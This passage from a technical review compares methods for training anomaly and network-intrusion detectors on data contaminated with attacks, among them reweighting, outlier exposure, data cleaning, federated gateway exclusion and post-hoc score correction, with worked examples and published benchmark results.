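| Arrhythmia | 14.6% | 0.740 | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| Cardio | 9.6% | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.733 |
| Thyroid | 2.5% | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The gain was largest on the least contaminated dataset, so α alone does not predict how much weighting helps. On Cardio, weighting made the detector worse because the best round came early and AUROC fell afterwards. Weighting changed the autoencoder's AUROC by no more than 0.003 on images of digits and clothing with 5% to 20% contamination. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies it has never seen.

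Other formulas lower the weights less abruptly. Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, inspect photographs of manufactured parts for defects. In each batch, they choose weights that reduce the influence of high-loss images without straying too far from equal weights. With their settings, a weight is proportional to

(0.9l + 0.1)^(−1.11),

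where l is the image's loss. Their losses are not reconstruction errors, but the early errors in the table can illustrate the formula. The scan would get 0.4% of the total weight and the backup 1.8%, compared with 10% each under equal weights. The backup would still have some influence, so the network could eventually learn it. Training starts with equal weights for a set number of epochs, presumably because early losses say little about which images are anomalous.

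### Raising the error of suspected attacks

Latent outlier exposure, the method of Qiu and colleagues, does more than ignore suspected attacks. It trains the network to give them high scores. Each record gets a hidden label yᵢ, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous, and training minimises

Σ [(1 − yᵢ) Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢ Lₐ(xᵢ)].

The normal loss Lₙ is the detector's usual loss, and the anomaly loss Lₐ has the opposite effect. For Deep SVDD, which scores a record by its squared distance d² from a centre, Qiu and colleagues use d² and 1/d². Minimising the first pulls a record towards the centre, and minimising the second pushes it away. Training repeats two steps on each batch:

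1. Rank the records by Lₙ − Lₐ. Label the top share as anomalous, using an assumed contamination ratio, and label the rest as normal.
2. Update the network once to reduce the combined loss.

After training, the detector scores new records with Lₙ alone, because later anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

The method's main experiments did not use autoencoders, but the same idea works with the reconstruction error e as the normal loss and 1/e as the anomaly loss. Ranking by e − 1/e gives the same order as ranking by e, so with an assumed anomaly ratio of 10%, the method labels as anomalous the same flow that trimming would drop. Early in training, that flow is the scan. The anomaly loss pushes the scan's error up only weakly, because at an error of 9 the slope of 1/e is about −0.01.

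Wrong labels can do much more harm. If the engineer assumes 30% contamination, the method also labels the backup and Web 8 as anomalies. At Web 8's error of 0.6, the slope of 1/e is −2.8, so training pushes the network to copy this flow badly almost three times as strongly as it would have pushed it to copy the flow well under the right label. In the late state, the method labels the backup as an anomaly even with an assumed ratio of 10%, and trains the network to copy it worse.

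Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested soft labels, which give a suspected record a label of 0.5 instead of 1. Its loss is then the average of Lₙ and Lₐ. If Lₙ is e and Lₐ is 1/e, that average is lowest at e = 1. Training would therefore lower the scan's error from 9 towards 1 and raise Web 8's from 0.6 towards 1. Whether an error of 1 looks suspicious depends on the units. Two of the detectors in the main experiments avoid this problem because they use probabilities, which soft labels pull towards one half.

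In the image experiments, 10% of the training data were anomalies, and the assumed ratio matched this exactly. On clothing images, NeuTraLAD, the detector based on learned transformations, reached an AUROC of 0.850 with plain training, 0.929 with hard labels and 0.925 with soft labels, compared with 0.947 when trained on clean data. On small colour photographs, both kinds of label raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.949, compared with 0.957 after clean training.

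The results on 30 tabular datasets were less consistent. With NeuTraLAD, hard labels gave a lower F1 than plain training on four datasets, and soft labels on one. On KDDRev, a network intrusion dataset among those four, F1 was 98.4% with plain training, 89.1% with hard labels and 98.6% with soft labels. On surveillance video, hard labels gave a lower AUROC than plain training at every contamination level, as this table shows.

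| α | Plain training | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.852 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
| About 30% | 0.666 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that the procedure can be overconfident when it assigns hard labels. The video results are consistent with this, because hard labels did much more harm at 20% and 30% contamination, where the method labelled more frames, than at 10%.

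The method tolerated some error in the assumed ratio. On the colour photographs, an error of five percentage points lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4%, and both versions still beat plain training. This is weaker evidence for a network operator, whose α might be 0.1% or 10%. On a clean training set, an assumed ratio of 10% would make the method treat a tenth of the normal traffic as attacks.

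The tabular tests may also make the method look better than it would against a real port scan. Qiu and colleagues kept the test anomalies out of the training data by planting copies altered by random noise that had as much variance as the anomalies. This noise scatters the planted records, which makes them harder for a network to learn and probably easier to pick out. Flows from a real port scan would be much more alike.

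Giving a suspected record a negative weight raises its error more directly. Beggel and colleagues do this in the last stage of their method, after earlier stages have identified suspects and excluded them from training. Because many suspects turn out to be normal, only the 20% with the largest errors get a negative weight, and the rest keep a weight of zero. Without some such limit, the approach is risky because the loss can keep falling forever as the network copies the suspects worse and worse, whereas 1/e cannot fall below zero.

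With 1% contamination, the method of Beggel and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.69 for a standard autoencoder. Most of this gain came from using an adversarial autoencoder, which trains its codes to follow a chosen distribution. It scored 0.91 without reweighting. On a harder task, with T-shirts as normal data and pullovers as anomalies, the standard autoencoder scored 0.74, the adversarial autoencoder alone scored 0.70, and the full method scored 0.81.

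The normality-calibrated autoencoder, which Kim and colleagues described in 2021, uses a generative network to produce artificial records that are very likely to be normal. It then labels each training record by its similarity to them, so it doesn't rely on reconstruction error alone to choose suspects. Training lowers the error of records labelled normal and raises the error of the others. But the generator learns from the same contaminated data, so if port scans are common enough, it could produce artificial scans that the method then treats as normal traffic.

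### Penalising the code instead of the record

DAE-LR, the penalised autoencoder of Nkashama and colleagues, pulls every record's code z towards a learned centre c with the penalty λ‖z − c‖², without trying to identify attacks. They derive the penalty from a constraint that every code must lie within a small distance of the centre. The assumption is that normal records can share a small region of the code space, whereas reproducing attacks would require codes further out.

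The paper discusses fixing c at zero or at the average code, but lets the network learn it instead. In a test on synthetic two-dimensional data, centring the codes on their average produced a boundary that could cause more false alarms. This may be because attacks in the training data shift the average.

In the results given earlier for α = 12%, the penalised network had an F1 of 93.3% on KDDCUP and 42.0% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, compared with 69.9% and 23.4% for the plain autoencoder. Its recall on the attack class was 98.9% on KDDCUP, compared with 71.4% for the plain autoencoder. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, recall was 41.6% compared with 26.6%, so the penalised network still missed more than half of the attacks.

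A simple case shows when the penalty can protect a detector. Take a linear autoencoder with room for every direction in the data, and suppose that training also penalises the squared decoder weights with a strength of μ. Along a direction with variance v, the best network reproduces only a fraction

1 − √(λμ/v)

of each record's distance from the average. If v is below λμ, it does not reproduce the direction at all. Without a penalty on the decoder, μ is zero and the network reproduces everything, however large λ is. That is the rescaling problem described earlier.

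With λμ = 0.1 and attacks shifted by 5 along x₃, the network reproduces 38% of the shift when α is 1% and 71% when α is 5%. The protection therefore weakens as attacks become more common. The network also reproduces rare normal behaviour poorly. If nightly backups make up 0.5% of the records and shift another feature by 5, the network reproduces only 14% of that shift.

λ is also hard to choose. If it is too small, it has little effect, and if it is too large, the autoencoder also reconstructs normal traffic poorly. Nkashama and colleagues do not state the λ they used for their main results, and without labels an engineer cannot directly tell which value detects attacks best.

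### What a few labelled attacks add

Operators sometimes have a few confirmed attacks from past incidents. Angiulli and colleagues use such examples in AE-SAD, which trains an autoencoder to copy normal records and to output something quite different for labelled anomalies. With every feature scaled to between 0 and 1, the loss for a record x with copy x̂ is

(1 − y)‖x − x̂‖² + λy‖(1 − x) − x̂‖².

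The label y is 1 for a known anomaly and 0 for everything else. A labelled attack with features of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore has a target of 0.1 and 0.9. If the network reaches that target, the attack's squared reconstruction error is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A fixed target keeps the loss from falling without limit, as it can with a negative weight.

The method works poorly for features close to 0.5, because the target is then almost the same as the input. Angiulli and colleagues tested this by squeezing all pixel values of digit images into the range 0.4 to 0.6. AUROC was 0.977 with the usual target and 0.988 with an alternative that moves every value by exactly 0.5.

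Labels can also help with anomalies that a plain autoencoder reconstructs well even when trained on clean data. In the earlier experiment with the digit 8 as normal data, the AUROC for the digit 1 rose from 0.278 to 0.985 with 100 labelled examples of the digits 1, 3, 5 and 9. The digit 4 had no labelled examples, but its AUROC still rose from 0.943 to 0.990. The AUROC for the digit 2, also unlabelled, rose by only 0.006.

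Hidden attacks still cause problems because AE-SAD treats them as normal and trains the network to copy them. If hidden and labelled attacks are nearly identical, the network gets conflicting targets for the same input and learns to output a weighted average of the two. Suppose there are 6,000 normal records, 300 hidden attacks and 150 labelled ones. With λ = 1, the best output for an attack is a third of the way from an exact copy to the opposite target, which gives 11% of the intended error. With λ = 40, the labelled attacks carry as much total weight as the normal records, and the output gives 91% of the intended error.

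Angiulli and colleagues chose a λ of about this relative size for their contamination tests. In one test, the digit 3 was normal, and both the hidden anomalies and 150 labelled ones came from the digits 4, 5 and 6. They report pollution as a share of the normal records, so their highest level, 12.5%, is an α of about 11%. As pollution rose from 0.25% to 12.5%, AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.864 for a standard autoencoder and from 0.968 to 0.955 for AE-SAD.

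AE-SAD can improve detection with far fewer labels. Another test used only two labelled examples of each of nine anomalous classes and left roughly 880 other anomalies hidden among about 6,000 normal images. With bags as the normal class in a set of clothing images, AUROC was 0.541 for the standard autoencoder and 0.940 for AE-SAD. With the digit 8 as the normal class, the figures were 0.750 and 0.843.

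Das and Bhuyan add ten labelled images of defects per product category, along with artificial defects, and gradually reduce the weight of high-loss images. With 20% contamination, their method had an average AUROC of 0.929 on one set of product photographs and 0.874 on another. An earlier method with similar weighting but no labelled defects scored 0.873 and 0.807. The newer method also combines three anomaly scores, so labels do not explain the whole difference. When Das and Bhuyan varied the number of labelled defects, most of the improvement came from the first ten.

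In Angiulli and colleagues' contamination tests, the labelled anomalies always came from the same classes as the hidden ones. But an operator may have labelled examples of last year's port scan while the training data contains an unknown intruder's traffic. If the two have little in common, the labels will not stop the network from learning to reproduce the intruder's traffic.

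## Removing suspected attacks, or correcting the scores afterwards

Engineers can also try to delete the attacks from the training data and then train an ordinary detector on what remains. The main objection to cleaning is that the attacks have to be identified first, and an autoencoder trained on the same contaminated data may already have learned to copy them. Most cleaning methods therefore use a signal other than the error of a fully trained network. Another approach leaves the data and detector unchanged and corrects the detector's scores with outside information.

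### The circularity objection

The simplest cleaning method trains a detector, scores the training data with it, deletes the records with the highest scores and trains a second detector on the rest. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) proposes this design, called SROC, for finding faulty products. It assumes that most of the training images show parts without defects, so the first detector will still give defective ones higher scores.

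The earlier linear example shows how abruptly removing suspected attacks can fail when the score is reconstruction error. Normal records have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along x₁, x₂ and x₃, attacks shift x₃ by 5, and the bottleneck has size 2. Suppose an engineer deletes the 10% of records with the largest errors. At α = 4%, the network still keeps x₁ and x₂, so the average error is 23.05 for attacks and 0.05 for normal records, and the deletion removes practically every attack.

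At α = 5%, the network has switched to x₁ and x₃, so each record's error depends only on x₂, where the two classes look the same. The deletion removes 10% of the attacks and 10% of the normal records, so α is still 5%. It also removes the most extreme values of x₂, cutting the variance along x₂ from 1 to about 0.62. The variance along x₃ stays at 1.20, so the second network's training favors copying the attacks even more strongly.

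Cleaning by reconstruction error therefore works best when the network can still detect the attacks. Removing them is useful even then, because attacks left in the data could raise a threshold computed from training errors. But cleaning can't fix a network that has already learned to reconstruct the attacks.

SROC avoids part of the problem by using features from a network already trained on other data. Defects in the factory's own images can't affect those features, but they can still affect the detector fitted to the features.

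### Detectors trained on separate subsets

Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, use several detectors to clean the data. Their method, SRR, first trains a network on a task that needs no labels, such as working out how far an image has been rotated. It then uses the network's internal features as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into several equal subsets, usually five, and fit a simple one-class model to each.
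2. Score every training record with all the models.
3. Keep a record only if no model places it among its most anomalous γ percent.
4. Train the feature network further on the records that remain, then return to step 1 with the full training set.
5. When training has converged, clean the data once more and fit the final detector to the result.

A record deleted in one round can return in a later one, so early mistakes can be corrected. In the main image experiments, Yoon and colleagues set γ to twice the true contamination ratio. On small colour photographs with 10% contamination, a comparable detector without cleaning had an AUROC of 0.836, and SRR raised this to 0.899. Training on clean data gave 0.921. On a version of the KDDCUP network data in which attacks are the minority, SRR nearly doubled the F1 of another detector at 2.5% contamination.

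The method also deletes many normal records. With 4% contamination in the photographs, it removed about 80% of the anomalies and less than 20% of the normal images, which lowered α to about 1%. In another test, with 6% contamination, 72% of the deleted images were normal. Yoon and colleagues therefore argue against methods that train a detector to give high scores to all suspected anomalies.

They also tested which parts of the method matter, using the photographs with 6% contamination. AUROC was 0.855 without cleaning and 0.862 with five models but no deletions. It rose to 0.893 when a majority of the models had to flag an image before deletion, and to 0.910 when one model's flag was enough. AUROC was 0.885 when the feature network trained on all the data and only the final detector used the cleaned set. Cleaning therefore improved both the features and the final detector.

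SRR addresses the circularity objection by avoiding reconstruction error and by ensuring that most of the models that score a record weren't trained on it. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reconstruction error is a poor signal for outliers, and in their own tests on photographs, a detector based on it did much worse than the alternatives.

Training on separate subsets helps most with rare attacks. If the training data contain five similar attack flows, there is a 96% chance that at least one of five models trains on none of them, and a flag from that model alone can be enough to delete them. With 20 such flows, the chance falls to about 6%. A port scan with thousands of flows will appear in every subset, so the random split offers no protection, although simple models may still flag the scan if it barely changes their fit.

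SRR also needs an estimate of α to set γ. When α is unknown, Yoon and colleagues split the scores into two groups so that scores within each group vary as little as possible, and use the size of the anomalous group as the estimate. This gave an AUROC of 0.906 on the photographs, almost the same as with the true α. However, if the attacks already have ordinary scores, splitting the scores cannot show how many attacks there are.

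DUAD, a method from 2021, clusters the data and treats the tightest clusters as normal. It trains an autoencoder on them, then clusters the data again using the autoencoder's codes and makes a new selection. An attack that the autoencoder reconstructs well can therefore still be removed from the training set. But port-scan flows are so similar to one another that they could form one of the tightest clusters, and DUAD would then keep them as normal traffic.

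Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that DUAD is slow and must be given the contamination ratio. When they first cleaned the data with their own method, DUAD's F1 rose on most datasets, which suggests that DUAD's selection had left in some harmful records.

### Comparing training with and without suspect data

USDR compares a record's error when the network trains on that record with its error when the network does not. An ordinary web flow should have a low error either way, because the training data contain many others like it. An unusual record that the network has learned individually should have a much higher error when it is left out of training.

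When a linear network has spare capacity, training it without an attack can reveal the attack, even if a network trained on the attack copies it well. Suppose that 1,000 records include one attack, shifted by 5 along x₃, and that the rest have variances of 4, 0.011 and 0.01 along x₁, x₂ and x₃. If the attack is in the training data, a network with a bottleneck of 2 copies x₁ and x₃, and the attack's error is about 0.01. If the attack is removed before training, the network copies x₁ and x₂ instead, and the attack's error is about 25.

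But if the data contain 100 such attacks and an engineer leaves one out, the other 99 still train the network to copy x₃, so the error stays near 0.01. The engineer would have to leave out most of a port scan's flows at once to expose it this way.

Leaving out whole periods of training data can remove suspected attacks. Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets* to test whether a dataset contains hidden attacks. They examined UGR'16, which holds real traffic from an internet provider. Its training data run from March to June 2016, and its test data cover July and August and include attacks generated by the dataset's creators.

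In an earlier experiment, the autoencoders from Kitsune detected 74% of the botnet attacks in the test data after training on data from March and April. When the researchers added May to the training data, the detection rate fell to 1%. AUROC fell only from about 0.95 to 0.89, so a higher threshold may have caused many of the misses. Traffic associated with the botnet had risen from late May to mid-June, but the dataset labelled it as normal.

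In the full test, Medina-Arco and colleagues first lengthened the training period one day at a time and found that 40 days worked best. They then moved a 40-day window through the training data, trained a new detector at each position and scored it on the same test set. F1 fell by half, to 0.32, when the window reached 19 May, and was lowest, at 0.08, when the window ended on 29 May.

A drop like this indicates which data to inspect but doesn't prove contamination. Performance also fell by more than 15% when the training period reached 3 May, and Medina-Arco and colleagues could not tell whether an attack or unusual normal traffic was the cause. The test needs labelled attacks similar to the hidden ones, since a detector can miss a botnet without losing accuracy on anything else. It would also fail if an intruder were active throughout the recording, because every window would be contaminated.

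Without labels, an engineer could try to estimate α from the anomaly scores. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* describes a 2023 method that fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores. The circularity objection applies to this method too. In the linear example at α = 5%, attacks and normal records have the same error distribution, so the errors contain no information about α.

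### Tracking each record through early training

Bopeto, which Masakuna and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids the fully trained network. It records how each copy changes during the first ten epochs, when normal records still dominate the updates. The autoencoder trains on squared error as usual, but the method measures the quality of a copy by cosine similarity,

s = x·x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖),

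which is 1 when the record and its copy point in exactly the same direction. After each epoch t, Bopeto computes the change δₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁. A record's score is the standard deviation of its ten changes,

σ = √[(1/10) Σ (δₜ − δ̄)²],

where δ̄ is their average. An isolation forest then looks for unusual values of σ, and the method deletes the records that have them. The remaining data can train any detector.

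The following invented values cover five epochs instead of ten.

| Flow | Start | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web flow | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.107 |
| Attack with an unstable copy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.166 |
| Attack that the network learns slowly | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.000 |
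| Flow from a very common port scan | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.099 |

Masakuna and colleagues expect attacks to have unstable copies and therefore a high σ. The slowly learned attack has a low σ, but an isolation forest can flag unusually low values as well as high ones. The port scan is harder to find because, if it is common enough for the network to learn it as quickly as web traffic, its σ looks normal from the start.

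Cosine similarity also ignores size. If an attack has the same proportions as normal traffic but ten times the volume, an autoencoder's copy with the right proportions still has a similarity of 1 to the attack, even if its volume is wrong.

The researchers tested Bopeto on ten datasets: four of network traffic, one of card transactions, one of heart recordings and four of images. They contaminated the training data at nine levels, ranging from 7.2% to 41.2% for the heart recordings. Across eight kinds of detector, cleaning the data improved F1 by an average of 11.2% and accuracy by 7.3%. Bopeto removed up to 100% of the contamination and kept at least 90% of the normal records.

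Plain autoencoders gained much less than the average suggests. The table gives the average F1 on the six non-image datasets for plain autoencoders and for LOF, the detector based on local density.

| Dataset | Autoencoder, original data | Autoencoder, cleaned data | LOF, original data | LOF, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIOT (network) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| IDS (network) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
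| KDD (network) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| KITSUNE (network) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| CREDIT (card fraud) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

On the card data and three of the four network datasets, the autoencoder's F1 did not change, and its reported variation was 0.00. Contamination may not have harmed the autoencoder there, or its threshold may have been so low that it flagged nearly everything in every test. Either way, these results give little evidence that Bopeto repairs a damaged autoencoder. The main exception is the IDS dataset, where F1 rose by 0.10.

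Bopeto can run without a known contamination ratio, but its isolation forest still needs a threshold for how unusual a value of σ must be to count as an anomaly. As a result, it flags records in clean data too. Most of the normal records that Bopeto deletes lie in or near sparse regions of the data. These might include nightly backups, and deleting those would probably cause false alarms later. Masakuna and colleagues suggest that some of the deleted records may be harmful even in clean data, and recommend that people inspect them.

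The method also works less well when attacks make up more than about 23% of the data. One likely reason is that the attacks' values of σ are no longer rare. Earlier results showed that isolation forests have trouble detecting dense clusters of anomalies, and here the forest has only one number per record, σ, to separate attacks from normal data.

### Excluding whole gateways

Cleaning can also use where the records came from. FLANDRE, which Kamiguchi and Nishio published in July 2026, trains a separate model at each network gateway and excludes the gateways whose models differ most from the rest. The models are Deep SVDD networks rather than autoencoders, but the design could in principle work with other detectors.

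Training uses federated learning, in which a central server combines models without collecting the traffic itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model to every gateway.
2. Each gateway trains its copy on its own traffic and returns the result.
3. The server measures the distance dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − w‖ between each gateway's weights wᵢ and the shared weights w. It fits two bell curves to these distances and excludes the group with the larger average.
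4. The server averages the changes from the remaining gateways, giving more weight to those with more data, and updates the shared model.

The server skips the exclusion step at first, because all the models are still changing quickly and their distances are of little use. Later, most gateways' models represent normal traffic similarly, while gateways with infected devices keep shifting the model towards their attacks.

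In the main experiment, 10% of all training records were attacks. They were spread over about 20 of the 100 simulated gateways and made up half of the records at each affected gateway. The table gives the average F1 over 20 runs. It includes the soft-label version of latent outlier exposure, which trains on suspected attacks with a partly reversed loss.

| Method | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
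|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, clean data | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Deep SVDD, contaminated data | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Latent outlier exposure | 0.916 | 0.742 | 0.586 |
| Federated training without exclusion | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| FLANDRE | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

The exclusion step accounts for most of the gain on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, since federated training alone raised F1 by only 0.04. On all three datasets, latent outlier exposure did slightly worse than doing nothing, though Kamiguchi and Nishio may have put it at a disadvantage by reusing most settings from a plain Deep SVDD model tuned on ToN_IoT.

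All the scores come from the stopping point that worked best on the test set, which an operator could not know. This probably favours the other methods more than FLANDRE, because their F1 often peaked and then fell, while FLANDRE's stayed high once it had risen.

The circularity objection applies less to FLANDRE than to methods that score individual records. The more thoroughly a gateway's model learns the attacks in its data, the further its weights should move from the shared model, making the gateway easier to identify. This depends on most gateways being clean. On ToN_IoT, F1 stayed within 0.005 of the clean result as long as fewer than half of the gateways had attacks in their data. If most gateways had the same malware, the shared model would learn it, and the server might exclude the clean gateways instead.

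The number of devices behind each gateway therefore matters. If 4% of homes have an infected device and infections are independent between homes, about 4% of gateways are contaminated when each serves one home, and about half when each serves 17. The operator of a single industrial plant with one archive of sensor readings has no others to compare it with.

The simulation also makes suspicious gateways easier to recognise than they would be in practice. Every gateway drew its normal traffic from the same pool, so attacks were the only systematic difference between them. In a real network, a hospital's gateway might differ from those of private homes for harmless reasons. The server could exclude it, and the finished detector would then treat the hospital's ordinary traffic as suspicious. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave this problem to future work. Because the algorithm always looks for two groups,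 it may also exclude gateways when none is infected.

Excluding a gateway also discards its normal traffic. In the main experiment, perfect exclusion would remove all the attacks along with about 11% of the normal records.

### Correcting the scores of a finished detector

An operator who has bought a detector may be unable to retrain it or examine its training data. EPHAD, the method proposed in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, leaves such a detector unchanged and adds outside evidence to its scores:

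adjusted score = s(x) + T(x)/β.

Here s(x) is the detector's score for how normal a record looks, such as an autoencoder's negative reconstruction error. T(x) is the evidence that the record is normal, and β controls how much that evidence counts. With a very small β, the corrected score depends almost entirely on the evidence, while a very large β leaves the original score. Most of the experiments use β = 0.5.

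The formula comes from treating the detector as an estimate f(x) of how likely each record is. Contamination makes f(x) too high for attacks. EPHAD multiplies f(x) by exp(T(x)/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the total probability is still 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the sum above, and Z can be ignored because it doesn't affect the ranking.

The paper proves that the correction brings f closer, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true distribution of normal data exactly when the average of T(x)/β over normal records exceeds log Z. In the linear example at α = 5%, a web flow and an attack both have an average score of −1. Suppose the evidence T(x) is 0 for normal records and −1 for attacks, perhaps because the attacks contact an unusual number of ports. With β = 0.5, the attack's average score falls to −3 while the web flow's stays at −1. The average of T(x)/β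 over normal records is 0 and log Z is about −0.04, so the condition holds.

Evidence that varies greatly among normal records can fail this condition. If nightly backups also contact many ports, their scores will fall as much as the attacks' scores. The choice of β also depends on the units of the detector's score. Evidence between −1 and 0 can change a score by at most 2, even when errors range up to 42.7.

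The table gives some of the paper's results with 10% contamination and β = 0.5, as AUROC.

| Detector | Data | Evidence | Detector alone | Evidence alone | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastAD | Solar power plant | Two temperature rules | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.935 |
| Deep SVDD | Network intrusions | Isolation forest | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.814 |
| Deep SVDD | Glass samples | LOF | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
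| CFLOW | Colour photographs | CLIP | 0.655 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Reverse distillation | Industrial parts | CLIP | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| Isolation forest | Pen-written digits | LOF | 0.819 | 0.472 | 0.556 |

The method worked best at the solar plant. The evidence came from two rules about thermal images: the temperature should not change suddenly from one image to the next, and it should stay close to the day's average. These rules were poor detectors by themselves, but using them recovered about two thirds of the AUROC lost to contamination. Training on clean data gave an AUROC of 0.949.

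CLIP is a large model that compares images with written descriptions, such as "damaged cable". On the photographs, CLIP did better alone than combined with the contaminated detector, so the large improvement over CFLOW is weak evidence for the value of combining them. On the industrial parts, CLIP was weaker than the detector, and the adjustment worsened results far more than it improved them.

To answer the circularity objection, the evidence must come from outside the contaminated training set. CLIP and the temperature rules fully meet this requirement, but LOF and isolation forest meet it only partly, because EPHAD fits them to the new data it is scoring. If those data contain a large port scan, its flows may make one another look normal, as they would in a contaminated training set.

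The operator also has to know whether the evidence is more reliable than the detector, which normally requires labels. The paper proposes setting β without labels by comparing the confidence of the detector and the evidence, each computed from the records' ranks among the test records. But any two lists of scores without ties contain the same ranks, so the published formula gives a β of about 1 whatever the data. Some of the reported results moved further towards the evidence than they did with β = 0.5, so the experiments may have used a somewhat different calculation.

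Adding evidence also changes the scale of the scores, so the operator has to set a new threshold, which contaminated data could again make too high.

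## How the robust methods compare, and what they require

Most of the methods described so far were tested on data and against competing methods that their inventors chose. In 2026, Donné and colleagues compared nine detectors under common conditions. No detector performed best on every dataset, and a plain autoencoder did about as well on average as the best methods that work without labels.

### Nine detectors on four sets of machine data

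Three of the nine methods have no special protection against contamination: a plain autoencoder, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest. The others include the robust deep autoencoder, SRR and USDR. WIRACAD, an earlier method by the same group, repeatedly reweights records by their errors. READ chooses a useful subset of the training data through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Donné and colleagues tested one version of READ without labels and one with labels for 5% of the clean training data.

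The plain autoencoder, SRR, USDR and WIRACAD all used the same small network, with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, so differences in their results should come mainly from how they handle contamination. But using this network also changed SRR, which was designed to avoid reconstruction error but here deletes the records with the largest reconstruction errors.

All four datasets record machine faults rather than attacks, so nobody was trying to make the anomalies look normal. The truck dataset has 76,000 records with 170 features, and its anomalies are failures of the air pressure system. The ship dataset covers gradual wear in naval propulsion plants, and the bearing dataset records 17 bearings until they fail. The Server Machine Dataset contains abrupt faults.

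In the first of two experiments, each method trained on all the records without their labels, including those used for the final evaluation. The table gives AUPRC for three datasets and monotonicity for the bearings. Monotonicity is the net rise in the anomaly score over a bearing's life divided by the total size of all the score's rises and falls, so a score that never falls has a monotonicity of 1.

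| Method | Ships | Trucks | Servers | Average AUPRC | Bearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| One-class SVM | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Isolation forest | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Robust deep autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SRR | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| USDR | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
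| WIRACAD | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| READ, no labels | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| READ, 5% labels | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

USDR was best on ships and second worst on trucks. SRR did well on trucks and servers but was second worst on ships. Donné and colleagues suggest that deleting records suits sudden faults, while WIRACAD's continuous weights suit gradual wear. The bearing results fit that idea, although they vary widely between bearings. WIRACAD only matched the plain autoencoder on ships.

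A summary chart in the paper doesn't match the paper's detailed results. The chart ranks the plain autoencoder below SRR, WIRACAD and the one-class SVM, but in the detailed results the plain autoencoder ties with SRR and WIRACAD in average AUPRC and beats the SVM on all three datasets.

The robust deep autoencoder did about as well as the plain one on trucks and ships, but much worse on servers. Its sparse table may have absorbed normal variation in the server data, which can happen when λ is too small, but the experiment did not test this.

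Labels for 5% of the clean data raised READ's average AUPRC from 0.39 to 0.56. All of that gain came from trucks, where AUPRC rose from 0.07 to 0.62. On ships and servers, READ did slightly worse with labels. The result is good evidence that a few labels can help a lot where the method otherwise fails, but only weak evidence that they help in general.

### Rising contamination

In the second experiment, the methods were trained on one part of the data and scored records they had not seen, which is closer to what an intrusion detector does. The table shows each method's change in AUPRC from its own result at the lowest contamination ratio, which was 1.7% for trucks and 4.5% for servers.

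| Method | Trucks, α = 6.4% | Trucks, α = 45.9% | Servers, α = 14.8% | Servers, α = 61.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | −21.0% | −55.4% | −23.5% | −29.3% |
| One-class SVM | −12.4% | −69.1% | −21.1% | −47.4% |
| Isolation forest | −0.8% | −14.3% | −14.9% | −49.5% |
| Robust deep autoencoder | −7.2% | −87.8% | −23.4% | −43.9% |
| SRR | −2.4% | +8.5% | −14.2% | −24.5% |
| USDR | −9.4% | −24.9% | −23.7% | −23.1% |
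| WIRACAD | −11.9% | −46.8% | −22.5% | −26.8% |
| READ, no labels | −8.1% | −39.7% | −9.3% | −32.4% |
| READ, 5% labels | −3.6% | −51.1% | −18.3% | −50.2% |

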